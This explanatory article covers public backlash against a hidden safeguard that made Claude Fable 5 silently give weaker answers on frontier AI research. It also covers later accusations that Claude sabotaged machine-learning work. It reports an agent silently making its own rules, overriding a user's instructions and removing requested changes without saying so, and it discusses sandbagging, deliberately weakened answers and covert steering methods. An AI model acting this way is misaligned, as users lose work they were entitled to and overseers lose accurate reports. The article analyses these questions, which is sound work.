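# Public backlash against AI safety work and its confusion with manipulative product design

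## What AI safety work, manipulative design and covert steering are

AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing harm caused by artificial intelligence systems. The people who do it include academics who study how future systems might escape human control, nonprofits that test new models for dangerous abilities, government officials, and teams inside AI companies that stop chatbots from helping with weapons or fraud. Most people encounter only the company teams' work, in the form of product features such as refusals, warnings, and the routing of some requests to a weaker model.

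Backlash against AI safety work is public anger or distrust toward the people who do it and their aims. It may begin with a complaint about one product. In June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened its help on some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic walked back the policy amid what the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called widespread outrage from researchers. Someone who learns of such a hidden change may find it hard to distinguish from manipulative design. Manipulative design means product features that influence users by bypassing their judgement, usually for the company's gain, such as a chatbot that flatters people so that they keep paying.

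Conflation means treating manipulative design and safety work as the same thing. A user can dismiss a real safeguard as a trick, or a company can pass off a self-serving feature as protection.

### What counts as AI safety work

AI safety has no settled definition. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

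Some AI safety work involves no experiments, such as catalogues of possible harms (from biased output to bioterrorism) and arguments about whether advanced systems would come to seek power. Other researchers study existing models. They measure whether a model can give usable instructions for making a chemical weapon, pose as ill-intentioned users to see which harmful requests it fulfills, or trace its internal computations to learn why it answers as it does. Alignment research tries to make systems act in line with human interests, including systems too capable for people to check directly. In one proposal, two AI systems debate an answer and a human judges which one won. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also include methods that operate while people are using a model, such as content filters, written instructions to the model and direct changes to its internal activity. Audits and proposals for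 regulation are also part of AI safety work.

They contrast this with two narrower ideas. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with disasters that future systems might cause. They find this view in how several safety organisations describe themselves, sometimes alongside a broader official definition. Under the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety only so far as it uses the methods of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely each one is.

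Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject both the catastrophic and the engineering definitions of AI safety. They argue that a good definition should explain what familiar safety projects have in common, and that using it should reduce harm. The catastrophic definition explains this poorly, since a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because they were in its training text. The engineering definition leaves out philosophical work on power-seeking and proposals to license large models. Either definition would also lower the priority of some useful research before anyone had weighed its merits. One worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophe, and their reply will not reassure readers who think catastrophe is likely. They argue that work on catastrophe would have to compete with other work on the basis of expected harm reduction, and they suspect that it would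 not come out ahead.

They also warn that the catastrophic version could let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. This is a form of safetywashing, which more generally means presenting commercial or capability work as safety work.

The broad definition is hard to use outside academia because it classifies research by its aim, which users cannot see. They see the label "safety", which companies apply widely. The help pages in Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection cover age checks, identity verification, a crisis helpline, reports of child sexual abuse material, requests from the police and a bounty for people who find flaws. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes filters that block harmful prompts, with more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break the rules, and acknowledges that the filters make mistakes. The label therefore covers both a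 theoretical paper on power-seeking and a filter that stops a nurse from getting help with a lab result.

For questions about public anger, it is more useful to define the safety field by its members: the researchers, nonprofits, officials and company teams whose main work is reducing harm from AI. This definition includes Anthropic's safeguards team but not Anthropic as a whole, which sells access to its models.

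### How a company changes a deployed model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns input text into output text. Customers normally use it over the internet, so the company that runs it can change its behaviour at any time.

The easiest way for a company to steer a chatbot is to change its instructions. A system prompt is text that the company places ahead of the user's first message. According to its *System prompts* page, Anthropic uses one in its apps to give Claude the current date and to encourage habits such as a particular format for code. The company publishes the core prompts, which lets outsiders compare versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared versions for Fable 5.1 and found a long new ban on quoting lyrics, added within days of the news that two music publishers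 were suing the company. He also found that Anthropic had removed older rules against inviting the user to keep talking, which were meant to discourage dependence on the chatbot. Some instructions, including those for ending an abusive conversation, were in blocks that Anthropic does not publish.

A prompt change can also be entirely secret. In May 2025 someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the prompt of its chatbot Grok to make it give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reported that xAI called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's prompts.

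Prompts apply to everyone unless a classifier picks out particular requests. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags the ones that fit a category. The company decides what happens after a flag. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that when a user seems to be producing spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt for that conversation or, in a few cases, stop the reply.

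Safeguard classifiers sometimes treat harmless requests as dangerous, and these errors are called false positives. Companies partly choose how many false positives to accept. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would block many legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's own tests.

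The company can also route a flagged request to a different model. At launch, Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report for the release, says that people using the Claude apps get a notice of which model answered. This is a visible fallback, because the company tells the user about the switch to a weaker model. OpenAI disclosed less when it began testing a similar router in ChatGPT in September 2025. The router moved sensitive and emotional conversations to other models one message at a time, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

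Steering vectors work inside the model. As a model processes text it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage of the computation. For Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers had two small open models give answers that showed a trait, such as flattery, and answers that did not. The difference between the two sets of activations is the vector for that trait. If *a* is the model's activation at some point and *v* is the vector, steering replaces *a* with

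*a* + α*v*

while the model is writing. The number α sets the strength. With a positive α the models flattered the user more; with a negative α they did so less. Subtracting the vectors for bad traits that a model had picked up in training did reverse the change in personality, but it also made the model less capable in general.

The public had seen something similar in 2024, when Anthropic let people talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude in which it had amplified an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had not told the model to role-play or trained it on new data. Users understood the effect because Anthropic had announced it and because the model kept mentioning the bridge. A vector that made the model write slightly worse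 code would not produce such an obvious sign.

The last method is further training, or fine-tuning. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) explains that full fine-tuning updates billions of parameters and is expensive, whereas parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number and freezes the rest. The most common version freezes a table of weights *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* (*d* by *r*) and *A* (*r* by *k*), where *r* is small. The company then trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and an *r* of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. *EvoPref* (2026) reports that under 1% is typical. Since the original weights do not change, the company can use the addition for some requests and not others.

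Retraining a model that people already use is also routine. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and each involved new training. It withdrew one in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would fix this by refining its training techniques and system prompts, the same kinds of tools that can produce flattery.

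Users can check little of this because they see only the text that comes back and occasionally some statistics about it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) identifies this imbalance in information as the main obstacle to catching a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Outside auditors can do somewhat better. In tests for *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit gave a score of 0.53 when the provider had swapped in a different base model and 0.04 when only the setting for randomness had changed slightly. It flagged the second change 8% of the time, barely more often than it raised false alarms. The audit was designed to ignore such small adjustments, and a steering vector might be easier to detect than a change in randomness. Still, a change within one model looks much harder to detect from outside than a swap between two.

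### Open and hidden changes

Covert steering means changing what an AI system does for a user, without telling them, to serve an aim they did not choose. A hidden safeguard is covert steering whose stated purpose is to prevent harm. In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic named "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods for the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

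Whether a change is hidden is a separate matter from whom it benefits.

| | For the user's benefit | For someone else's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | A banner in Claude's app sends people with questions about the 2024 US election to a reliable voting site | Claude's published system prompt forbids it to reproduce song lyrics |
| **Hidden** | ChatGPT moves a distressed user to another model and names that model only if the user asks | Someone changes Grok's unpublished prompt to produce a set answer on a political topic |

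The boundaries between the cells are blurry. OpenAI explained its router publicly, and its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) adds that mental health experts guided the design, so a defender could argue that the example belongs one row up. The lyrics ban is visible to anyone who reads system prompts, but few customers do. The ban protects songwriters, and it also protects Anthropic in court.

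Covert steering fills the bottom row, but only some of it is a hidden safeguard. The ChatGPT router qualifies, if it was in fact hidden. The Grok change does not, since nobody said it was meant to prevent harm. The Fable 5 safeguard belongs at the bottom right because Anthropic meant it to protect the public from a faster AI race, while the burden fell on the person typing the request. Much manipulative design belongs in the same cell because it also serves someone other than the user and works best when unannounced. A user who discovers such a change knows that it was secret and not for their benefit, but has to rely on the company that hid it to explain the motive, which is what would distinguish a safeguard from a trick.

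### Anger at a product, a company or the field

People may object to such a change for different reasons. Backlash against a product is about what the product does. After OpenAI introduced its router, paying subscribers complained that it switched them away from the model they had picked whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Letting subscribers turn the router off would resolve that complaint.

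It would not address the accusation, which some subscribers also made, that OpenAI was secretly giving them inferior models. That is backlash against a company over its honesty and motives, so it can continue after the feature that set it off is gone. xAI seems to have understood its Grok problem this way. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that, besides publishing the prompts, xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing them without review and a team to watch for incidents around the clock.

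Backlash against the safety field affects people who had no part in the decision that provoked it. A newspaper reader might dismiss a nonprofit's warning about a new model because "safety" has come to sound like a company's excuse, and a legislator might vote against funding a government testing institute for the same reason. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the June 2026 release, shows how closely criticism of a product can be tied to concern about the field. It describes Fable 5's visible filters as frustrating but well within Anthropic's rights, and calls the hidden safeguard "the damaging part of the safety story". The commentary is already concerned with the standing of safety as a cause as well as with one chatbot, although one commentator's view doesn't show what the public thinks.

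Anger at a product becomes anger at the safety field only if a person blames the company for the product and then sees the company as typical of everyone who works on safety. Many people dislike a feature but think no worse of the company that made it, and others distrust the company but have no view of AI safety researchers elsewhere. It is easier to see the company as typical when companies, nonprofits and government institutes all call their work "safety".

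## The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 and the later sabotage accusations

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had at first considered models this capable too dangerous to release because of their skill at finding flaws in software. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release.

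The dispute that followed was about one paragraph of documentation, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. In late November, users made a similar accusation against later Claude models, but this time Anthropic denied that any hidden safeguard existed.

### The fourth safeguard

Anthropic's launch post described three new safeguards: one for cybersecurity, one for biology and chemistry, and one for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. All three used the visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback.

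Anthropic described a fourth safeguard in Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card but did not mention it in the launch post. It applied to what the company called frontier LLM development, the work of building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed text to a model in the first stage of training), infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of accelerators (the specialised chips that AI runs on).

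*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording. Under that wording, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively, rather than pass them to another model, and the user would see nothing unusual. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a further assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", which for a flagged request meant a cooperative answer of deliberately lower quality.

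Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could therefore be large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would alter roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1), though they probably send far more than average, which would lower the share. The estimate covered only the requests that the safeguard would weaken. Many more people had reason to wonder about their own answers, because researchers whose work fell outside the target had no way to confirm that it did.

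Anthropic said it added the safeguard for safety reasons, because it feared that Claude would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's faster, possibly without comparable protections. It admitted that it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. The safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break that ban. Because the safety rule and the commercial rule applied to the same requests, Anthropic could be accused of protecting its business.

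A later part of the card describes two concerns that Anthropic tracked while developing the safeguard, both about model welfare, the question of whether its models might have experiences that matter morally. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, along with what the company described as apparent distress. The failures suggest that it is hard to weaken one skill in a running model without disturbing the rest of its reasoning. The launched version of the safeguard produced no more apparent distress than the unaltered model showed, judged by outward signs and by measurements of the model's internal activity. Anthropic also gave Claude models its internal documents on the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by launch.

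### Who objected

Criticism began within hours of the release. Willison, who found the passage through a post by Jonathon Ready, believed Anthropic had never announced silent interventions of this kind before. He thought the justification was close to science fiction and disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

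Many critics objected mainly that they could no longer trust any answer in their field. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post from the online AI safety community, points out that a researcher would never know whether the safeguard had altered a reply. The model might appear to be trying its best while sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The post also calls the safeguard's scope broad and slippery, and suggests that many people in AI would now feel unable to rely on Fable 5 for research at all.

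Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, told followers that it was appalling to be cut off in an underhand way from using leading models in his work. Goldman reported that he said the policy marked Anthropic "clearly as anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety".

Others quoted by Goldman objected to the power the safeguard gave Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that the company would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. In his view, the frontier would still advance, but with a greater imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who co-led an effort at Anthropic to build an AI scientist before leaving the company, imagined Claude apologising to an Alzheimer's researcher for "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". He objected that concentrating these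 capabilities in one place slows science as a whole.

Dean Ball, a former adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was concerned about the safety field's reputation. He wrote that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour by AI companies. Ball was predicting spillover, in which distrust of one wrongdoer spreads to others in the same category. He made the prediction on the first day, before anyone could have measured such an effect.

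The AI researcher Ethan Caballero called the backlash "the angriest reaction from AI researchers that I've ever seen in my life", in a post that Pearl (2026) reproduces in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*. According to Goldman, the critics included safety experts who normally side with Anthropic as well as its usual opponents. But Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, focused on how well Fable 5 performed rather than on its restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but found the safeguards too quick to trigger. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether safety or competition, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but that hiding the intervention was a serious mistake.

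Goldman's report is good evidence of how prominent AI researchers and commentators reacted, but weak evidence of how customers in general did. None of the critics in it points to a particular answer that Fable 5 had weakened. They objected to what Anthropic had written about its own product, so none of them disputed that the safeguard existed.

### The reversal and its cost

On 10 June, Anthropic told Wired that it would make the safeguard visible, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), which credits the story to Maxwell Zeff. Anthropic told Wired and Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. ClaudeDevs, an account for developers, then explained that Anthropic had made the safeguard invisible because it wanted to launch quickly. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it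 robust takes time, and an invisible one could be narrower.

| | As launched on 9 June | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged request in Claude's apps** | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer | Opus 4.8 answers |
| **Flagged request sent by a developer's software** | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer | Anthropic refuses it and returns a reason, unless the developer has opted in to a fallback or uses an interface where fallback is the default |
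| **Notice** | None | Every time |
| **False positives, according to Anthropic** | Very few | Possibly more while it refines the classifiers |

Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives with the visible version while the company refined the classifiers. In the revised system card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and promised to make detection more precise.

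The card reports how often visible safeguards interrupted Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic ran each task five times, and in 20.9% of the trials Fable 5 hit a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5. Some of the refusals may have been correct, since command-line work can resemble hacking, and the 20.9% figure is not specific to AI research. Still, the rate is much higher than a programmer would expect from the launch post, which gave a figure of under 5% of sessions.

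Users can tell when a visible safeguard misfires and can complain, but only the company is in a position to notice when a hidden one does. Outsiders therefore cannot compare false positives before and after the change, and they have only Anthropic's word that the hidden safeguard made very few errors.

Anthropic stopped concealing the restriction but did not remove it. Willison welcomed the reversal but said Anthropic should have dropped the whole category of refusals. Mowshowitz said Anthropic had fixed the mistake within 48 hours.

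Anthropic published a revised system card on 11 June with a list of changes. It rewrote Section 1.5, so the original description of the methods is now available only in copies other people made. It kept the passage on model welfare but added a note that the passage concerned the earlier version. It also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the hidden safeguard, which had appeared in a section on the risk that a Claude model might undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic was thus treating such interference as a danger if a model did it unprompted, while selling a model it had designed to give some of the same researchers worse help.

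Access to both models stopped on 12 June for a different reason. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, attributes the suspension to a US government export-control directive. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, also mentions government directives. Neither source connects the suspension with the hidden safeguard. Users had at most a couple of days to try the visible replacement before they lost access to Fable 5.

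### An open limit on Fable 5.2

By September Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presented the model partly as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with a new restriction on AI research, which Anthropic announced on the launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The software writer Breunig (2026) quotes the announcement in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. Anthropic wrote that during training it had limited the model's progress in the research skills most likely to speed up AI development. These include improving the architecture of large language models and optimising kernels, the small programs an accelerator runs to carry out an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. In those areas, the model performs at about the level of Opus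 5.5, another Claude model.

The June safeguard left the model's ability in place and interfered when a classifier flagged a request, so two customers could get different quality from the same model. The limit on Fable 5.2 is instead part of the trained model and applies to everyone, whatever their stated purpose. Anthropic wrote that it does not alter these capabilities while serving the model. Anthropic also uses visible fallbacks to Opus 5 for a few topics, including kernels for some less common accelerators.

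Anthropic announced the limit, so it is not covert steering in the sense used here. But the announcement is on a launch page and individual answers carry no notice, so a customer who has not read the page will see only that an expensive new model is mediocre at writing kernels.

The limit's scope is also unclear. Anthropic stated that the training changes did not affect agentic coding (programming in which the model works through many steps alone), hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German article on the dispute, notes that Anthropic cannot rule out effects on tasks that users regard as ordinary machine learning. For example, writing a custom kernel to speed up a small image model is both ordinary machine learning and the kind of work the limit covers. Breunig points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2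 does worse than a competing model, GLM-5.3. This result is consistent with the announced limit and gives no reason to suspect a second, secret one.

### The accusations of November

On 24 November the developer Pietro Schirano, who has done contract work for Anthropic, wrote on X that anyone using Claude models for machine-learning research would find that "they'll try to sabotage the work at every stage". He had written a set of instructions called DoNotSabotage that sent such work to competing models. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied the next day that the company does not degrade answers about AI research at serving time, and mentioned the training limit on Fable 5.2. In a Reddit thread about the complaint, Pearl found many users who reported the same experience and broadly saw it as anticompetitive.

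A developer of pixel-art tools known as Astropulse, who doubted the claims, then reported testing them on their own project. The post on 26 November reached 1.2 million views, according to *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), a preliminary study on Xinya Du's website. The post showed images from two models, one built with help from Claude and the other with help from Google's Gemini Neon. The images from the Gemini-assisted model looked better after 4,000 training steps than those from the Claude-assisted model did after 24,000.

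The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Claude被指蓄意破坏AI研究* (2026), describes what Astropulse found in the code:

- Claude had documented a standard method of training on several image sizes but had written a different one into the program.
- It had frozen the part of the model that responds to text, although Astropulse had told it not to.
- It recomputed the numerical representations of the text at every step, although Astropulse had asked it to store them.
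- An inefficient way of combining updates repeated some work four to six times per step.

Astropulse concluded that these choices together had slowed training and raised its cost. Gemini Neon then reviewed some of Astropulse's other projects, and one of its repairs made an agent system 70% more efficient.

A third complaint had little to do with AI research. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating platform Keeper, was using Claude to build filters for race and IQ. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. Other users were more troubled by the product than by Claude's behaviour.

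Arbus gave a longer answer on 27 November. He wrote that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work and that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. According to KIberblick, he also said that overcaution occurs outside machine learning and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the new training limit. He called the June safeguard a mistake, said Anthropic had withdrawn it on 10 June, and blamed part of the alarm on screenshots of the outdated system card.

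Those screenshots are the clearest link between the two episodes, because people were using an abandoned policy as evidence about current models. Breunig, who doubts the sabotage claims, thinks people working at the leading edge of AI have little trust in Anthropic, largely because of the June decision. His explanation is plausible, since the company had already admitted to doing what it was now accused of. But the openly announced limit on Fable 5.2 also gave users a reason to suspect interference.

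### What the logs and tests can show

Four explanations fit a disappointing session on a machine-learning project, and each would leave somewhat different signs.

| Explanation | Anthropic's position | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| **A hidden safeguard at serving time** | Denies having used one since 10 June | Unexplained weakness on flagged AI research, compared with equally hard work on other subjects |
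| **The training limit** | Announced it on 9 November | Fable 5.2 does no better than Opus 5.5 on kernels or model architecture, however the user words the request |
| **Overcaution** | Suspects it in some cases | A log in which Claude makes a rule for itself and later follows it against the user's instructions |
| **Ordinary error** | Accepts that Claude makes mistakes | Other companies' models make similar mistakes on the same kind of task |

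Astropulse's comparison cannot separate them. The two training programs differed in several ways at once, and a step may not have involved the same amount of work in both. Each assistant had only one project, so luck could explain much of the gap. The code audit is more informative, because needlessly repeating a calculation is inefficient no matter who notices it, but it shows only that the defects existed. Gemini Neon was reviewing finished code, and a reviewer often finds faults that the author missed. Without the same audit of Gemini's code by Claude, it is impossible to tell whether Claude's share of faults was unusual.

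Kozloski published a timestamped account of Claude's work, which he called "receipts". Pearl, who accepts the description only for the sake of argument, writes that the agent made a rule that contradicted the staff's request. It appeared to agree to add the race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal. This behavior matches the sign of overcaution in the table, and it concerns a subject that neither the June safeguard nor the Fable 5.2 limit was meant to cover. It is also a serious fault, because a customer whose instructions an agent has secretly overridden is in much the same position as one affected by a hidden safeguard. Pearl thinks the two cases differ in intent, and a log of the agent's actions contains no direct evidence of what Anthropic intended.

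Some users asked Claude itself, and Schirano reported that the model would admit to a mistake without explaining it. Breunig considers such admissions worthless as evidence, because a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for good work. Asking can still help a little, since the answer may reveal a forgotten instruction from much earlier in the session.

Breunig's own experience supports ordinary error as the explanation. During some unusual experiments, Claude took passing remarks as instructions and silently changed many variables in the next run, which then had to be repeated. Written rules for experiments, such as changing one thing at a time, largely fixed the problem. Similar trouble occurred with GPT and GLM models, and even with models that had their guardrails removed. If this account is right, an agent can ruin an experiment without any safeguard being involved.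 It is one person's account, but others can easily try the remedy.

The study on Du's website is the only controlled experiment among these reports. According to KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), it covered 295 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5.5. Only the introduction to each task changed between the three conditions. The first condition gave Claude the plain task. The second added that its code would become training data for a new language model, and the third also added that no human would review the result. If Claude were holding back on work that might help a competitor, its results should get worse from the first condition to the third.

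The main task came from KernelBench, a benchmark in which the model writes kernels to speed up existing code. A kernel counted as a success if it compiled, gave correct results on fresh inputs and ran faster than PyTorch, the standard software. *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), from the Japanese site らぼまる, quotes the results. In the initial experiment, the success rate fell from 0.92 with the plain task to 0.69 with the full introduction, a relative drop of 25%. Several measures of effort per session rose by 42% to 62%.

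The drop in quality shrank to 7% in a rerun with 36 new kernel tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from a 25% drop to an 11% improvement. That range includes no effect and only just includes the original result. The study's opening chart still shows the first experiment, though its caption says the later gap was smaller and inconclusive. The increase in effort was more consistent across runs.

The second task was to repair a bug the experimenters had planted in the training code of nanoGPT, a small language model. Claude took an average of 5.7 turns with the full introduction, compared with 4.8 with the plain task. Sessions took about a minute and a half either way, and Claude found the same fix in all of them. Because every run succeeded, this task could not have revealed a modest loss of ability.

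According to the study, a model that was sandbagging would be expected to do less work, not more. Claude may be spending more time checking its code, but the cause is not established. The results therefore count against the claim that Claude gives up or cuts corners when it learns that its work will help to train another model. They also show that an irrelevant sentence in the prompt can make a session considerably more expensive.

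The results do not rule out the other explanations. Opus 5.5 lacks Fable 5.2's training limit, so the experiment could not detect that limit's effects. A hidden classifier that reacted to the kernel task itself would have weakened performance equally in all three conditions, so comparing them would not have revealed it. The sessions were also short, but Arbus described overcaution as a problem in long tasks, and the most detailed complaints came from whole projects.

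A better test would have several models carry out the same long project many times, with reviewers who did not know which model had written which code. Even that would show only a difference in quality. Finding out whether a safeguard had acted on a particular request would require Anthropic's own records. Arbus asked affected users to send their session numbers, which Claude Code displays on request, so that the company could investigate. Users would then have to trust Anthropic's account, unless it let an outside auditor see the same records. Users could also publish complete transcripts, but when Breunig wrote on 27 November, the public evidence consisted mainly of screenshots.

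## The argument over hiding a safeguard from users

Many critics of the June safeguard accepted that Anthropic could refuse to help with some AI research, and objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert made that case in two essays. The first appeared on Interconnects on the day of the release, and the second, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* (2026), came after the reversal. Anthropic now agrees that hiding the safeguard was wrong, so the best arguments for hiding it come from Anthropic's account of its decision and from outsiders who worked out the reasoning before rejecting it.

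### The case for hiding

Anthropic mainly argued that a hidden safeguard gives less feedback to people trying to evade it, so it can be narrower and interrupt fewer people who are doing nothing wrong. Mowshowitz concedes that, judged only by the answers people received, the hidden safeguard was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements.

Two early reports about the visible version fit this argument. According to a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 while a researcher was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. A reader of Lambert's second essay reported being flagged for asking why few people had followed up on an obscure 2012 reinforcement-learning paper. Neither request looks like an attempt to build a frontier model. But these are anecdotes, and the hidden version might have flagged the same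 requests.

A hidden safeguard was also quicker to launch. Lambert answered that a company shouldn't release a model until it can meet its own safety targets. Mowshowitz points out that customers would then have had to keep using Opus 4.8 for everything. Both are right about the trade-off, but the delay might have been short, since Anthropic promised visible fallbacks "starting this week" when it changed its mind. By Lambert's estimate, it had already held back models of this class for at least two months.

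Defenders can also point out that terms of service and account bans do little against foreign adversaries. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later named these adversaries as the safeguard's primary target. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about whether secrecy would delay a determined and well-funded group for long, and Anthropic withdrew the safeguard before anyone could find out.

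Anthropic used visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could kill people, which is odd if secrecy makes a safeguard stronger. The post raises this puzzle without solving it. Anthropic may have avoided secrecy there because a secretly weakened reply about biology could mislead a doctor or a laboratory. Another possibility is that blocking nearly all biology questions at launch affected far fewer paying customers than an equally broad block on machine learning would have, which would make the secrecy look partly like a commercial convenience.

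Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would have affected only about 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz replies that this is the wrong measure. He thinks worry about interference in 3% of requests, even if it happened in only 0.03%, would be far worse than a visible switch to Opus 4.8 in 0.3%, because Opus 4.8 is still a good model and users would know when they were getting it. His percentages are illustrative, and the comparison depends on how much trouble the worry causes. It would cause a good deal if researchers started rechecking sound work or stopped using the model.

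The last defence is that Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, when it could have stayed silent and outsiders would have struggled to notice. A company trying to deceive its customers would probably not have published its methods. But the launch post left this safeguard out and promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". A customer who read only that post would have concluded that every such restriction was visible. The disclosure also made researchers suspicious without giving them a way to check whether they were right.

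### What a researcher can infer from a poor answer

An invented example shows how much suspicion would be reasonable. A researcher sends 1,000 requests to a model with a hidden safeguard. The safeguard steers 1% of them, and all of those answers turn out poor. Of the other 990 answers, 20% are poor for ordinary reasons, such as a hard question or a mistake by the model. The researcher therefore gets 10 poor answers because of steering and 198 for other reasons. The chance that steering caused any particular poor answer is

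10 / (10 + 198) ≈ 0.048,

or about 5%.

The safeguard steered 10 of the 208 poor answers, so a researcher who blames it for a poor answer will be wrong about 19 times out of 20. But the researcher cannot tell which answers were steered, and so cannot rule out the safeguard as the cause of any of them. A visible fallback would put a notice on the 10, and the researcher would know that the rest were ordinary failures.

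Asking the question again does little to show whether a safeguard caused a poor answer. A second poor answer could mean that the safeguard caught the question twice or that the question is too hard for the model. A good answer could mean that the classifier missed the question the second time. Classifiers can be inconsistent. One user reported in the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* that Fable 5's visible cybersecurity filter blocked a harmless debugging question but allowed it in a new conversation.

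The 5% figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Share of requests steered | Share of other answers that are poor | Chance that steering caused a poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.03% | 20% | 0.15% |
| 30% | 20% | 68% |

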